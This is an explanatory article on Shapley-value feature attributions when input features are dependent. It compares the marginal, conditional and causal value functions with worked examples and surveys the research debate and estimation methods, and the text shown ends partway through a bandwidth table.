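# Shapley values for dependent features: conditional, asymmetric and causal variants

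## How Shapley values treat features that depend on each other

Shapley values divide a model's prediction for a single case among the input features. For example, if a bank's model predicts that an applicant's risk of default is well above average, the Shapley values for that applicant divide the excess among income, age and the other features. Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way to share a team's earnings among its members. It is now one of the most popular ways to explain the output of models too complex to read directly, such as tree ensembles and neural networks.

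The method works well when features are independent, but real features rarely are. For example, older people have had more time to finish a degree, and warm days cluster in summer. Calculating a Shapley value requires working out what the model would predict if only some of the features were known. When the known features carry information about the unknown ones, there is more than one reasonable way to do this, and different ways divide the same prediction differently among the features. The conditional, asymmetric and causal variants all address this problem, starting from the same formula.

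### Features as players

Picture a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day, an illustration from Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Write v(S) for the profit when the group S turns up. To share out the profit of a fully staffed day, let the employees arrive one at a time and credit each of them with the rise in profit at the moment of arrival. The trouble is that the credit depends on the order. If two people have the same skill, whoever comes second adds little. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order of arrival:

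φ_i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders π, of [ v(i and everyone before i in π) − v(everyone before i in π) ]

Here φ_i is the Shapley value of player i, and n is the number of players, so there are n! orders and each gets weight 1/n!. Many papers write the same quantity as a sum over groups S that exclude i, with weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. That weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

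To explain a prediction, let the features be the players. A coalition S is then a set of features whose values one treats as known, and the value function v(S) is usually the model's expected output when one knows only those features. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four axioms that single out the formula:

- Efficiency: the values of all the players add up to v(everyone) minus v(no one), which for a model is the prediction minus the average prediction.
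- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value in it is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two.
- Nullity: a player whose arrival never changes v, whoever is already there, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them get equal values.

No other way of dividing the total satisfies all four. (The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives only three axioms for Shapley's original version, because the efficiency axiom there already covers players who contribute nothing.)

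All four axioms are about v. They don't specify how to construct v from the model f, which is where dependence between features causes problems.

### Filling in the unknown features

A typical model is a function that needs a value for every feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the SHAP method, that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. Calculating v(S) therefore requires a rule for what values to give the features that are not in S.

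One option is to train a separate model on every subset of the features. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method for linear models that does this, but the number of models doubles with each added feature. Replacing the features outside a subset with a fixed baseline, such as zero, takes less computation, but the result can depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with gender among its inputs, applied to a man. For the same model and the same man, a baseline of zero gives gender a Shapley value of 0 if the data code male as 0, and −10 if they code male as 1.

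The usual alternative is to fill the empty slots many times with values drawn from a probability distribution and average the predictions. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put the common choices into one formula of this kind, with a fixed baseline treated as a distribution that has all its weight on one point. The choices then differ only in the distribution, and three rules for choosing it matter for dependent features. Below, x_S stands for the actual values of the known features in the case at hand, and capital X for features that still vary at random.

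**The marginal rule** is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. It holds the known features at x_S and draws the rest from their overall distribution, regardless of x_S. In practice, one takes a background dataset, overwrites the columns in S with x_S in every row, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the outputs. Because the unknown features in each altered row come from the same original row, the rule keeps the dependence among them and drops only their dependence on the known features, as *QuadraSHAP* (2026) points out. An altered row may describe a person who could not exist. Frye and colleagues point out that in census data, such a row can pair "never married" with "husband".

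**The conditional rule** is v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S]. It averages only over cases that share the known values. If those values include "never married", the average excludes husbands. The rule requires estimating the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones for every coalition, which is difficult because real datasets often have few or no rows that match x_S exactly.

**The interventional rule** is v(S) = E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) starts from a model with one equation per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its causes. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. A causal graph shows these relationships with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly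 affects. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which can make them move together even if neither affects the other.

Seeing a feature's value and setting it can lead to different expectations for other features. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of obesity and sleep apnea. If a genetic predisposition raises the risk of both, and neither affects the other, learning that a patient is obese raises the expected severity of the patient's apnea, because obesity is evidence of the predisposition. Making the patient obese would not change the apnea. The conditional rule uses the expectation after seeing obesity, and the interventional rule uses the expectation after setting it. If obesity does cause apnea, and nothing confounds the two, these expectations are the same.

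The marginal rule ignores the dependence between the features in both cases. It gives the same v(S) as the conditional rule when the features are independent, but generally a different one otherwise, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in attribution with Shapley values.

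### "Interventional" in SHAP software means marginal

In SHAP, the most widely known software for Shapley values, "interventional" means the marginal rule. This can mislead readers, because formulas that look identical can mean different things. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the marginal rule as E[f(x) | do(S)], where "do" means only breaking the dependence between the known features and the rest. Heskes and colleagues write nearly the same expression but mean an intervention in the world, whose effects then spread to other features.

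*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains the logic behind the software's use of "interventional". It distinguishes a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Typing a different income into the form does not change the entry for education, so when one intervenes on some inputs, the others keep their ordinary joint distribution and the expected output is exactly E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. This requires no causal knowledge except that inputs cause outputs. It is a proper intervention, but on the algorithm's inputs rather than the person's true features. Heskes and colleagues called the real-world version "causal" because "interventional" was already taken, and Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer "marginal" for the software's version to avoid the ambiguity.

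The SHAP documentation for tree models describes two settings. It says that "interventional", which requires a background dataset, handles dependencies "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", and it cites Janzing and colleagues. The results don't show what causes what in the data, though a newcomer could easily read the description that way, and the software has no parameter for a causal graph. The "tree_path_dependent" setting needs no background data. It uses counts of how many training examples went down each branch of the trees, which *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes as only a rough approximation of the conditional distribution.

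Since version 0.47 the default has been "auto", which selects "interventional" if the user supplies background data and "tree_path_dependent" if not, so two analysts who both use the defaults may be using different rules. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes recent releases as defaulting to the marginal value function, but according to the documentation this is true only when the user supplies background data.

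Recent papers disagree about which value function is the usual one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the "interventional" value function the most common, defines it by the marginal expectation and refers the reader to Lundberg and Lee. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from a few months earlier, calls the conditional expectation the standard and also cites Lundberg and Lee. Both descriptions have some basis, because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, found it hard to compute, and replaced it with the marginal one by assuming that the features are independent. The marginal expectation has since become a competing definition, and researchers still disagree about which of the two is right.

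### A worked example

A model with two features is enough to show how far apart the rules can land. This one comes from Heskes and colleagues, with numbers filled in. The model is

f(x1, x2) = 10 × x2

so the first feature does not enter the prediction at all. Both features have mean 0, and they are dependent: the expected value of X2, given X1 = x1, is 0.8 × x1. For a concrete picture, let x1 be the season (higher means closer to midsummer), x2 the temperature, and the output the predicted number of bike rentals relative to an average day. The case to explain is x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, a warm day in the warm season. The prediction is 10 and the average prediction is 0, so there are 10 units to divide.

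With two features there are four coalitions.

| Known features | v(S), marginal rule | v(S), conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 0 | 8 |
| x2 only | 10 | 10 |
| x1 and x2 | 10 | 10 |

The marginal and conditional rules give the same value in three of the rows. With nothing known, the expected output is the average, 0. Once the temperature x2 is known, the output is 10, whatever the season x1 may be. The rules differ only in the row where the season is known but the temperature is not. The marginal rule draws the temperature from the whole year, which gives 10 × 0 = 0. The conditional rule draws it from days in the same season, when the expected temperature is 0.8, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8.

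A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the orders in which the features can be added. Under the marginal rule, x1 adds 0 and x2 adds 10 in either order, so the Shapley values are (0, 10). Under the conditional rule, x1 adds 8 if it enters first, which leaves 2 for x2. If x2 enters first, it adds 10 and x1 adds 0. The Shapley values are the average of (8, 2) and (0, 10), which is (4, 6).

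The season therefore gets either none or 40 percent of the credit, with the same model, data and formula. Both answers satisfy all four axioms. The conditional answer satisfies nullity even though it gives 4 units to a feature that f never uses, because nullity applies only to players who never change v, and under the conditional rule x1 changes v from 0 to 8.

The gap grows as the features become more strongly dependent. If 0.8 is replaced with α, the conditional rule gives (5α, 10 − 5α), which matches the marginal answer when α = 0. At α = 1 the rule gives (5, 5), because knowing either feature is enough to expect an output of 10 and the symmetry axiom then requires an even split.

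Under the conditional rule, the two features' values can also differ in sign. On an equally warm day in winter, x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. The prediction is still 10, and the marginal rule still returns (0, 10). The conditional rule returns (−4, 14), because the expected output given the season alone is −8, and adding the temperature raises it to 10.

Under the interventional rule, the value in the disputed row depends on which way the causal arrows run between the two features. The numbers above don't determine this, since Heskes and colleagues give four causal structures that all fit them.

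### Two separate choices

The calculation used one rule for v(S) to produce the table and gave each of the two orders a weight of one half. Either choice could have been different. Frye and colleagues show that any non-negative weights that add up to 1 preserve efficiency, linearity and nullity, and that only symmetry requires equal weights. Their asymmetric Shapley values use unequal weights so that known causes enter before their effects, and keep the conditional rule for v(S). Causal Shapley values, in their basic form, keep the weights equal and use the interventional rule for v(S). Heskes and colleagues call the two choices orthogonal and also study values that change both at once.

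In the example, the weights matter only under the conditional rule, where the two orders give different results, (8, 2) and (0, 10). Under the marginal rule, both orders give (0, 10), so the season gets no credit whatever the weights. This is partly because the model is so simple. If the effect of temperature on rentals differed by season, the order of entry could matter under the marginal rule too.

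## Choosing between marginal and conditional values

In the bike-rental example, the season got either 0 or 4 of the 10 units, and both answers satisfied Shapley's axioms. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which kind of value to use. Supporters of marginal values want to explain the function the computer runs, while supporters of conditional values want to explain how the model behaves on data that can occur, and regard its formula as partly arbitrary. Both camps have run experiments, but the definitions largely determined the results of several of them in advance.

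### Setting one input and leaving the others alone

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal values by distinguishing a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Setting one of those numbers does not change the distribution of the others, which gives the marginal rule. They conclude that Lundberg and Lee's software was right to use the marginal expectation, despite their theory calling for the conditional one, and that trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately is a mistake.

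Their main example has two binary features that are always equal. Half of all cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores x2. For the case (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

Under the marginal rule, knowing x2 alone leaves the expected output at 0.5. x2 adds nothing in either order, so x1 gets the whole 0.5. Under the conditional rule, knowing that x2 = 1 implies that x1 = 1, which raises the expected output to 1. x2 adds 0.5 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The general formula is φ_2 = x1/2 − 1/4, which is never zero.

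As in the bike-rental example, the nullity axiom still holds. It applies to v, and x2 raises v from 0.5 to 1 when it enters first, so the axiom does not require x2 to get zero. The conditional rule instead breaks the requirement that a feature get zero if changing it never changes the output of the model f. The marginal rule always meets this requirement, because overwriting a column that the model ignores cannot change any average.

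Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this requirement Dummy. They point out that Shapley's uniqueness theorem gives no support to any particular way of building v from f, although papers often cite it as if it did. They also tested the requirement on data from 442 diabetes patients. A lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, used only three of the ten available measurements. The conditional values nevertheless gave credit to the other seven. (Sundararajan and Najmi estimated them by averaging over patients with matching values, so some of that credit may be due to the estimation method.)

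A feature's conditional value can also move in the opposite direction from the prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f(x, y) = 100x + y, with three equally likely cases: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the prediction from 100 to 101, but the conditional Shapley value of y falls from about +16 to about −8. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 in these data, so observing y = 0 raises the expected prediction. Someone comparing the two explanations might conclude that increasing y lowers the prediction. The marginal value of y rises from −2/3 to +1/3, matching the 1-unit increase in the prediction.

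Some requirements on f are less convincing than others, though. Sundararajan and Najmi also want two features to get equal credit if they play the same role in f and have the same value. Suppose f = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and can each be 1 or 2, and the case to explain is (2, 2). If 2 is common for x1 and rare for x2, then x2 gets more credit under both rules. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues think x2 should get more credit, because its value is farther from its average and so moves the prediction farther from the average prediction. Deciding which properties of f the values should reflect therefore requires a judgement about what the explanation is for.

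### A benchmark that matches one side's definition

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules numerically. They used linear models, f(x) = α_0 + α_1 x_1 + … + α_n x_n, and took the true contribution of feature j to be α_j (x_j − E[X_j]), its coefficient times its deviation from the mean. They ran three versions of the test:

- Three Gaussian features, with new random coefficients, a new covariance matrix and a new case to explain in each of 1,000 runs. One coefficient was always zero.
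- Ten Gaussian features in almost the same set-up, with three coefficients fixed at zero.
- Real data on human activity from smartphones, with 561 features and 10,299 samples. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues picked four features at random and fitted a linear model that predicted one of them from the other three.

The marginal values came closer to the benchmark, and Janzing and colleagues present this as evidence that the marginal expectation is the better choice. But consider what happens under the marginal rule when feature j enters a coalition. Its term in the sum changes from α_j E[X_j] to α_j x_j, and the expected value of every other term stays the same. The feature thus adds α_j (x_j − E[X_j]) in every order, and this is its Shapley value. Chen and colleagues give the same formula in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

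The "true contribution" is therefore the same quantity as the marginal Shapley value. Estimated marginal values could differ from it only through sampling error, for example in estimating the mean of X_j. The coefficient multiplies that error, so the error vanishes where the coefficient is zero, and Janzing and colleagues found their most precise results for those features. The experiments measure how far conditional values lie from marginal ones, but they cannot show which are right, because anyone who thinks x2 deserves credit for carrying information about x1 would reject the benchmark.

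### Models that agree on all real data

The same pair of identical features also provides the simplest argument for the other side. Because x1 and x2 are always equal, many formulas produce the same prediction for every case that can occur. Here are four of them, all explained at (1, 1), where each predicts 1:

| Model | Marginal values of (x1, x2) | Conditional values of (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
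| x1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x2 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 6·x1 − 5·x2 | (3, −2.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

No test on real cases could distinguish these four models. Their conditional values are the same, but the marginal value of x2 ranges from 0.5, the whole amount to be divided, to −2.5. Larger coefficients would widen this range without limit.

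Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generalize the argument in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. Suppose a small number d of hidden quantities generates n features, with little noise. The data then fill only a d-dimensional surface (the "manifold") in the n-dimensional input space, and n − d equations hold for every real case. In the example the equation is x1 − x2 = 0. Adding a multiple of the left side of such an equation to a model changes its formula but none of its predictions on real data. The conditional rule evaluates the model only on the surface, so it gives all these versions the same explanation. The marginal rule combines values from different cases, which generally produces inputs off the surface, where the versions' predictions differ. Someone could exploit this to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute.

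Real features are rarely exact copies, but the problem remains when they are close. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, take two features that are noisy readings of the same hidden quantity, plus an independent third feature, all with mean 0. They compare the models

f_α(x) = (1 + α)·x1 + (1 − α)·x2 + x3

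for α between 0 and 1. As the noise shrinks, the predictions of these models on real data become indistinguishable. The conditional values of the first two features stay close to x1 and x2 whatever α is. The marginal values are (1 + α)·x1 and (1 − α)·x2, so at α = 1 the second feature gets nothing.

Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove that the conditional Shapley values of any two models differ by no more than the models' predictions do, when both differences are measured by root mean square over the data. Marginal values have no such guarantee when features are strongly dependent. If a company retrains its model every few months, the marginal explanations may therefore change substantially even when the predictions hardly change.

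*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) constructs a case in which the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, and shows that one can produce a particular pattern of SHAP explanations on the data by choosing the model's values off that surface. Such explanations then carry little information about how the model behaves on the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a method that estimates feature attributions from a dataset and the model's predictions, without access to the model. The explanations are meant to be true to the data "by necessity", because someone who sees only real cases and their predictions cannot tell which of the four models in the table produced them, and so cannot compute the marginal values.

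A supporter of marginal values can reply that the four models do differ. If the link between x1 and x2 breaks and the input is (1, 0), the first model will predict 1 and the second 0. An engineer who wants to know how a faulty sensor would affect the output needs to see that difference, but conditional values don't show it.

Frye and colleagues reply that the model was never trained on the unrealistic inputs that the marginal rule creates. Its outputs there may be erratic, so averaging over them is not a controlled study of how the model uses its inputs. In their example with images of handwritten digits, the marginal rule pastes some pixels of one digit onto another, and the classifier has to label the result. This objection is strongest for flexible models such as neural networks. A linear model behaves as predictably away from the data as on it, and in such a model a feature's marginal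 value depends on the model only through that feature's coefficient.

### The outlier test

Frye and colleagues wanted a task with a known right answer, so they generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. Each case had a hidden variable equal to 0 or 1. In 99 percent of cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of that variable. In the other 1 percent, the outliers, the first five features clustered around the opposite value. Frye and colleagues then trained an isolation forest, which flags cases that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest. It identified the outliers with 100 percent accuracy.

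Each outlier is an outlier because its first five features break the pattern, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if those five features had the five largest Shapley values. The marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level.

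The marginal rule fails here because it creates artificial outliers. Suppose the 15 normal features are known and all lie near 0. The rule fills in the other five from randomly chosen cases, and in about half of those the switch was 1. In those cases, the filled-in row has 15 features near 0 and five near 1, which is the pattern of an outlier. The forest flags these rows as outliers before the five anomalous features have entered the coalition, so those features get too little credit when they do enter.

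This is better evidence than the linear-model tests, because the benchmark does not follow from either definition. It still depends on what one wants to know. The forest flags mixed rows, so the marginal values correctly describe its response to them, but a person investigating a suspicious case wants to know what is odd about that case. The conditional values also had an advantage they lack in practice, because Frye and colleagues had designed the distribution and could draw from it directly. With real data, errors in estimating the distribution would lower the score.

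### The retraining test

Frye and colleagues ran another test on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest on ten yes-or-no features, recording the use of other drugs, to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD. Because there were so few possible answers, they could estimate the conditional rule directly from people whose answers matched. They averaged the Shapley values over the data, so that each feature's average measured its share of the model's accuracy.

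For comparison, they trained a separate forest on every subset of the ten features, 2^10 = 1,024 models in all. They then calculated Shapley values from these models' accuracy, so that a feature's value was the average gain in accuracy from making it available. These results agreed with the original forest's conditional values but not with its marginal values. SHAP's "tree_path_dependent" setting roughly followed the marginal values, although it is meant to approximate the conditional ones.

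The agreement has a simple mathematical cause. If a model predicts the true probability of an outcome y given all the features, then averaging its predictions over the unknown features, given the known ones, yields the true probability of y given the known features alone:

v(S) = E[p(y given X) given X_S = x_S] = p(y given x_S)

A good model trained only on the features in S estimates the same probability. For a perfect model, conditional values and retraining therefore have to agree, much as marginal values had to agree with the benchmark for linear models. The test still added some information, because the agreement held even though the forest was far from perfect, with an accuracy of about 82 percent. But retraining is a suitable benchmark only for someone who wants to know how well one could predict the outcome from part of the data.

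In another example from the same paper, Frye and colleagues suggest thinking of the two features as the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment, and of the outcome as death. More intensive treatment slightly lowers the risk of death at a given severity, but it goes with more deaths overall because doctors treat severe cases more intensively. Averaged over the data, the marginal rule gave treatment a negative share of the model's accuracy, as if including it made the predictions worse, while the conditional rule gave it a positive share.

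Conditional values are more useful for deciding what to record in a database, because treatment intensity helps to predict death when severity is unknown. But one patient's conditional values are a poor guide for a doctor choosing a treatment. Learning that the treatment is intensive raises the expected risk, so treatment can get a positive value even though the model predicts a lower risk with more treatment at the same severity.

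### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and they support their argument with an example of an application suited to each.

The experiment supporting marginal values used a logistic regression trained to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. Each applicant could lower the predicted risk by setting up to ten features to their means, in the order given by the Shapley values. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted log odds of default much faster than the conditional one. This again follows from the definitions. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so setting a feature to its mean removes exactly its marginal Shapley value, and no ranking could do better. The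 experiment also assumes that an applicant can change income while everything else stays the same, which may not be possible in reality.

The example favouring conditional values is more informative. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a lasso regression on these data and ranked the genes by their average Shapley values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the marginal ranking. When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and a dropped gene may be the real cause. Its marginal value is zero, but conditional values give it some of the credit, so it remains a candidate for further testing.

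The simulation determined the right answer independently of both rules, but the result does not show that scientists need conditional values, because they can spread credit across correlated features by changing the model instead. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with an elastic net, a variant of the lasso that spreads weight across correlated features. Its marginal values also recovered more true genes than the lasso's marginal values did, and they describe the two solutions as about equally effective. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds.

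Spreading credit also makes the values depend on which features are in the game. In a small simulation, Chen and colleagues explain f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the point (1, 1, 1), using features that each have mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional values are both 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.99, their conditional values become almost equal, at about 2.5 each.

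The same thing can happen with a feature that was never an input. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index to the list of features to explain, without changing the model. Body mass index received conditional credit because it correlates with the other features, and their shares shrank. Anyone who compares conditional values between two reports should therefore check that both used the same list of features.

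### Where the debate stands

The disagreement continues, but recent authors tend to concede more to the other side. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, still warns that ignoring strong dependence between features leads to misleading conclusions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) presents the f = x1 example as an argument for marginal values, but then mainly uses conditional ones. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* also uses conditional values, but accepts that marginal values have a principled causal interpretation and calls the choice "not a settled matter". Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, find that both kinds of value are vulnerable to manipulation and propose one of several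 compromises between them.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice matters to the people who read the explanations. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five risk datasets. They saw the model's score either alone or with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation. No kind of explanation reliably made their decisions more accurate. Conditional values did make participants more confident, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating to 1.58 times those without an explanation. For marginal values the figure was 1.11, too close to 1 to count as an effect. Participants rated as clearest a cruder rule that draws every unknown feature separately and so ignores all dependence.

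Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reasonably advise designers to be wary of conditional values, because these made participants more confident without making them more accurate. However, the comparison was not quite even. To produce explanations quickly, they trained an approximation for each kind of value and checked it against a slower calculation. The approximation picked the same top feature as the slower calculation 80 percent of the time for marginal values but only 63 percent for conditional ones, so the conditional explanations that participants saw were probably less accurate. The task was also to decide whether a case was risky, and neither advocates of marginal values nor advocates of conditional values had claimed that their values would help with that.

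### Which question calls for which rule

Sarpong and Commey match marginal values to the question of how the prediction would change if one forced a feature to a baseline value, and conditional values to how the expected prediction changes when one observes the feature. Most practical cases fit one of these questions, though some need an extra precaution.

An engineer who is debugging a model, or checking whether it reads a particular column, should use marginal values, because they are exactly zero for any feature the model ignores. A zero in one case does not prove that the model ignores the feature, since positive and negative contributions can cancel. If the model is flexible and the features are strongly correlated, the engineer should also look at some of the filled-in rows and check whether the model's outputs for them are meaningful.

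Miroshnikov and colleagues note that lenders in the United States have to tell rejected applicants which attributes in the model contributed to the decision. This too points to marginal values, since it would be odd to give a reason that the model never used. But with marginal values, two lenders whose models are equally accurate and make nearly identical predictions might give the same applicant different reasons. As a refinement, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing the applicant with a single reference case that has the same age and other unchangeable features. Those features then get no credit, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change.

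Conditional values suit a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about an outcome and treats the model as a stand-in for the data. They also suit an analyst who asks what is unusual about one case, as in the outlier test. The model must be accurate, or the values will reflect its mistakes as well as the data. Features with no effect of their own, such as a gene that merely varies with the one that matters, are also likely to receive credit.

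A team that monitors a model across retraining has reason to prefer conditional values for their stability. If the features fall into groups that are nearly independent of each other, the team can instead treat each group as a single player, which takes less computation. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that the marginal and conditional rules then give the same values when the groups are independent. In the example with two identical features, the pair gets 0.5 under either rule. However, the explanation no longer divides the credit within each group.

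Many people who ask for an explanation want to know what would happen if they changed a feature in real life. Marginal values do not necessarily answer this, because they come from interventions on the model's inputs. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which changing an input reveals a real cause. It uses a simpler quantity than the Shapley value, the average change in the prediction when a single feature is switched from 0 to 1 and the others are held fixed. This quantity is non-zero for direct causes of the outcome and zero for all other features if the model has learned the true probabilities, no relevant variable is missing, none of the features is a consequence of the outcome, and the statistical dependences in the data match the causal graph.

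If some causes are missing but leave traces in the observed features, the method can also pick out features that are not causes. If a missing cause leaves no such trace, Cheng and colleagues say that the results can no longer be interpreted causally. Even when all the conditions hold, the method finds only direct causes. A degree that raises income, and through it the chance of getting a loan, would show no effect in a model that already includes income. Crediting the degree for this indirect effect requires letting an intervention on one real-world feature change the others, which neither the marginal nor the conditional rule does.

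## Estimating conditional expectations from data

Conditional Shapley values require the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones for every coalition. With n features there are 2^n coalitions, and all but the empty and full ones have their own conditional distribution. That makes 254 distributions for eight features and 16,382 for fourteen.

Frye and colleagues averaged over matching rows in the drug survey, where the answers were yes or no. With continuous features, this method soon runs out of matching rows. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its value is 2 in the case being explained, and any row within 0.1 of that value counts as a match. A dataset of 1,000 rows has about 11 matches. If the case also has the value 2 on a second, independent feature with the same distribution, only about one row in 8,500 matches on both, so the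 dataset probably contains none.

Every estimator has to learn from rows that do not exactly match the known feature values. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) sorts the estimators into two families. Monte Carlo estimators draw many plausible sets of values for the unknown features, run the model on each set and average the outputs. Regression estimators learn the average output directly.

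### A case with a known answer

In a simple example, the features x1 and x2 are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. The model is f = x2², and the case to explain is x1 = 2 and x2 = 2. The prediction is 4 and the average prediction is 1, so the two Shapley values sum to 3. The only difficult coalition is the one in which x1 alone is known.

The marginal rule ignores x1 and gives v({1}) = E[X2²] = 1. Under the conditional rule, X2 given x1 = 2 is normal with mean 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The expected square of a variable is its squared mean plus its variance, so

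v({1}) = 1.6² + 0.36 = 2.92

The conditional Shapley values are then 0.96 for x1 and 2.04 for x2, while the marginal ones are 0 and 3.

Replacing x2 with its conditional mean avoids sampling but gives 1.6² = 2.56, which omits the variance. This shortcut is exact only for models that are linear in the unknown features. For other models, an estimator has to reproduce the whole conditional distribution or learn the average output another way.

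An estimate has some sampling error even when the draws come from the correct distribution. With 250 draws per coalition, as Olsen and colleagues used for most methods, the estimate of 2.92 has a standard error of about 0.13, which falls to about 0.06 with 1,000 draws.

### Assuming a distribution

The simplest Monte Carlo estimator assumes that all the features together follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. It needs only their means μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which one can calculate from the training data in a moment. Write R for the unknown features. Given x_S, these are again Gaussian, with

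- mean: μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)
- covariance: Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

Here Σ_RS is the block of Σ that contains the covariances between unknown and known features, and the other blocks are defined the same way. With one known and one unknown feature, these formulas give the values 1.6 and 0.36 above. The formulas use the same μ and Σ for every coalition.

The Gaussian assumption is clearly wrong when the draws include impossible values, such as a negative income. It also fails when two features have a curved relationship, or when one feature's spread depends on another's value, because the conditional covariance in the formula does not depend on x_S. The method cannot directly handle categorical features such as occupation. If some known features are almost copies of each other, Σ_SS is nearly singular, and small errors in the covariances can produce large errors in the conditional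 mean.

A Gaussian copula relaxes part of the assumption. It keeps each feature's own distribution as the data show it, and uses the Gaussian only for the dependence between features. The procedure has three steps:

1. Convert each value to its percentile in the training data, and the percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable. An income at about the 98th percentile becomes 2.
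2. Draw the unknown features on this new scale with the Gaussian formulas. If savings have a correlation of 0.8 with income on this scale, one draw might be 1.6.
3. Convert each draw back. A value of 1.6 corresponds to about the 95th percentile, so the filled-in savings are those of a person at that percentile.

The draws now stay within each feature's observed range, however skewed the feature is. But Olsen and colleagues note that a Gaussian copula cannot represent features that tend to take extreme values together, such as two share prices that fall together mainly in a crash. There are more flexible copulas, and other families of distributions with known conditional formulas, but their parameters are harder to estimate.

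### Weighting similar rows

One can avoid assuming a distribution by filling in the unknown features from real rows that resemble the case on the known ones. Olsen and colleagues test a version that Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed in 2021. It measures the distance between the case x and training row i with a scaled Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of the features' variances and correlations:

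D_i = √[ (x_S − x_S,i)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − x_S,i) / |S| ]

A Gaussian kernel turns the distance into a weight, w_i = exp(−D_i² / 2σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. The method keeps just enough of the highest-weighted rows to make up, say, 95 percent of the total weight. It then combines each kept row's values for the unknown features with x_S, runs the model, and takes the weighted average of the outputs.

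The bandwidth controls how similar a row has to be. In the worked case, one can calculate what the method would return with unlimited data and no cut-off:

| Bandwidth σ | Estimate of v({1}) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 2.13 |
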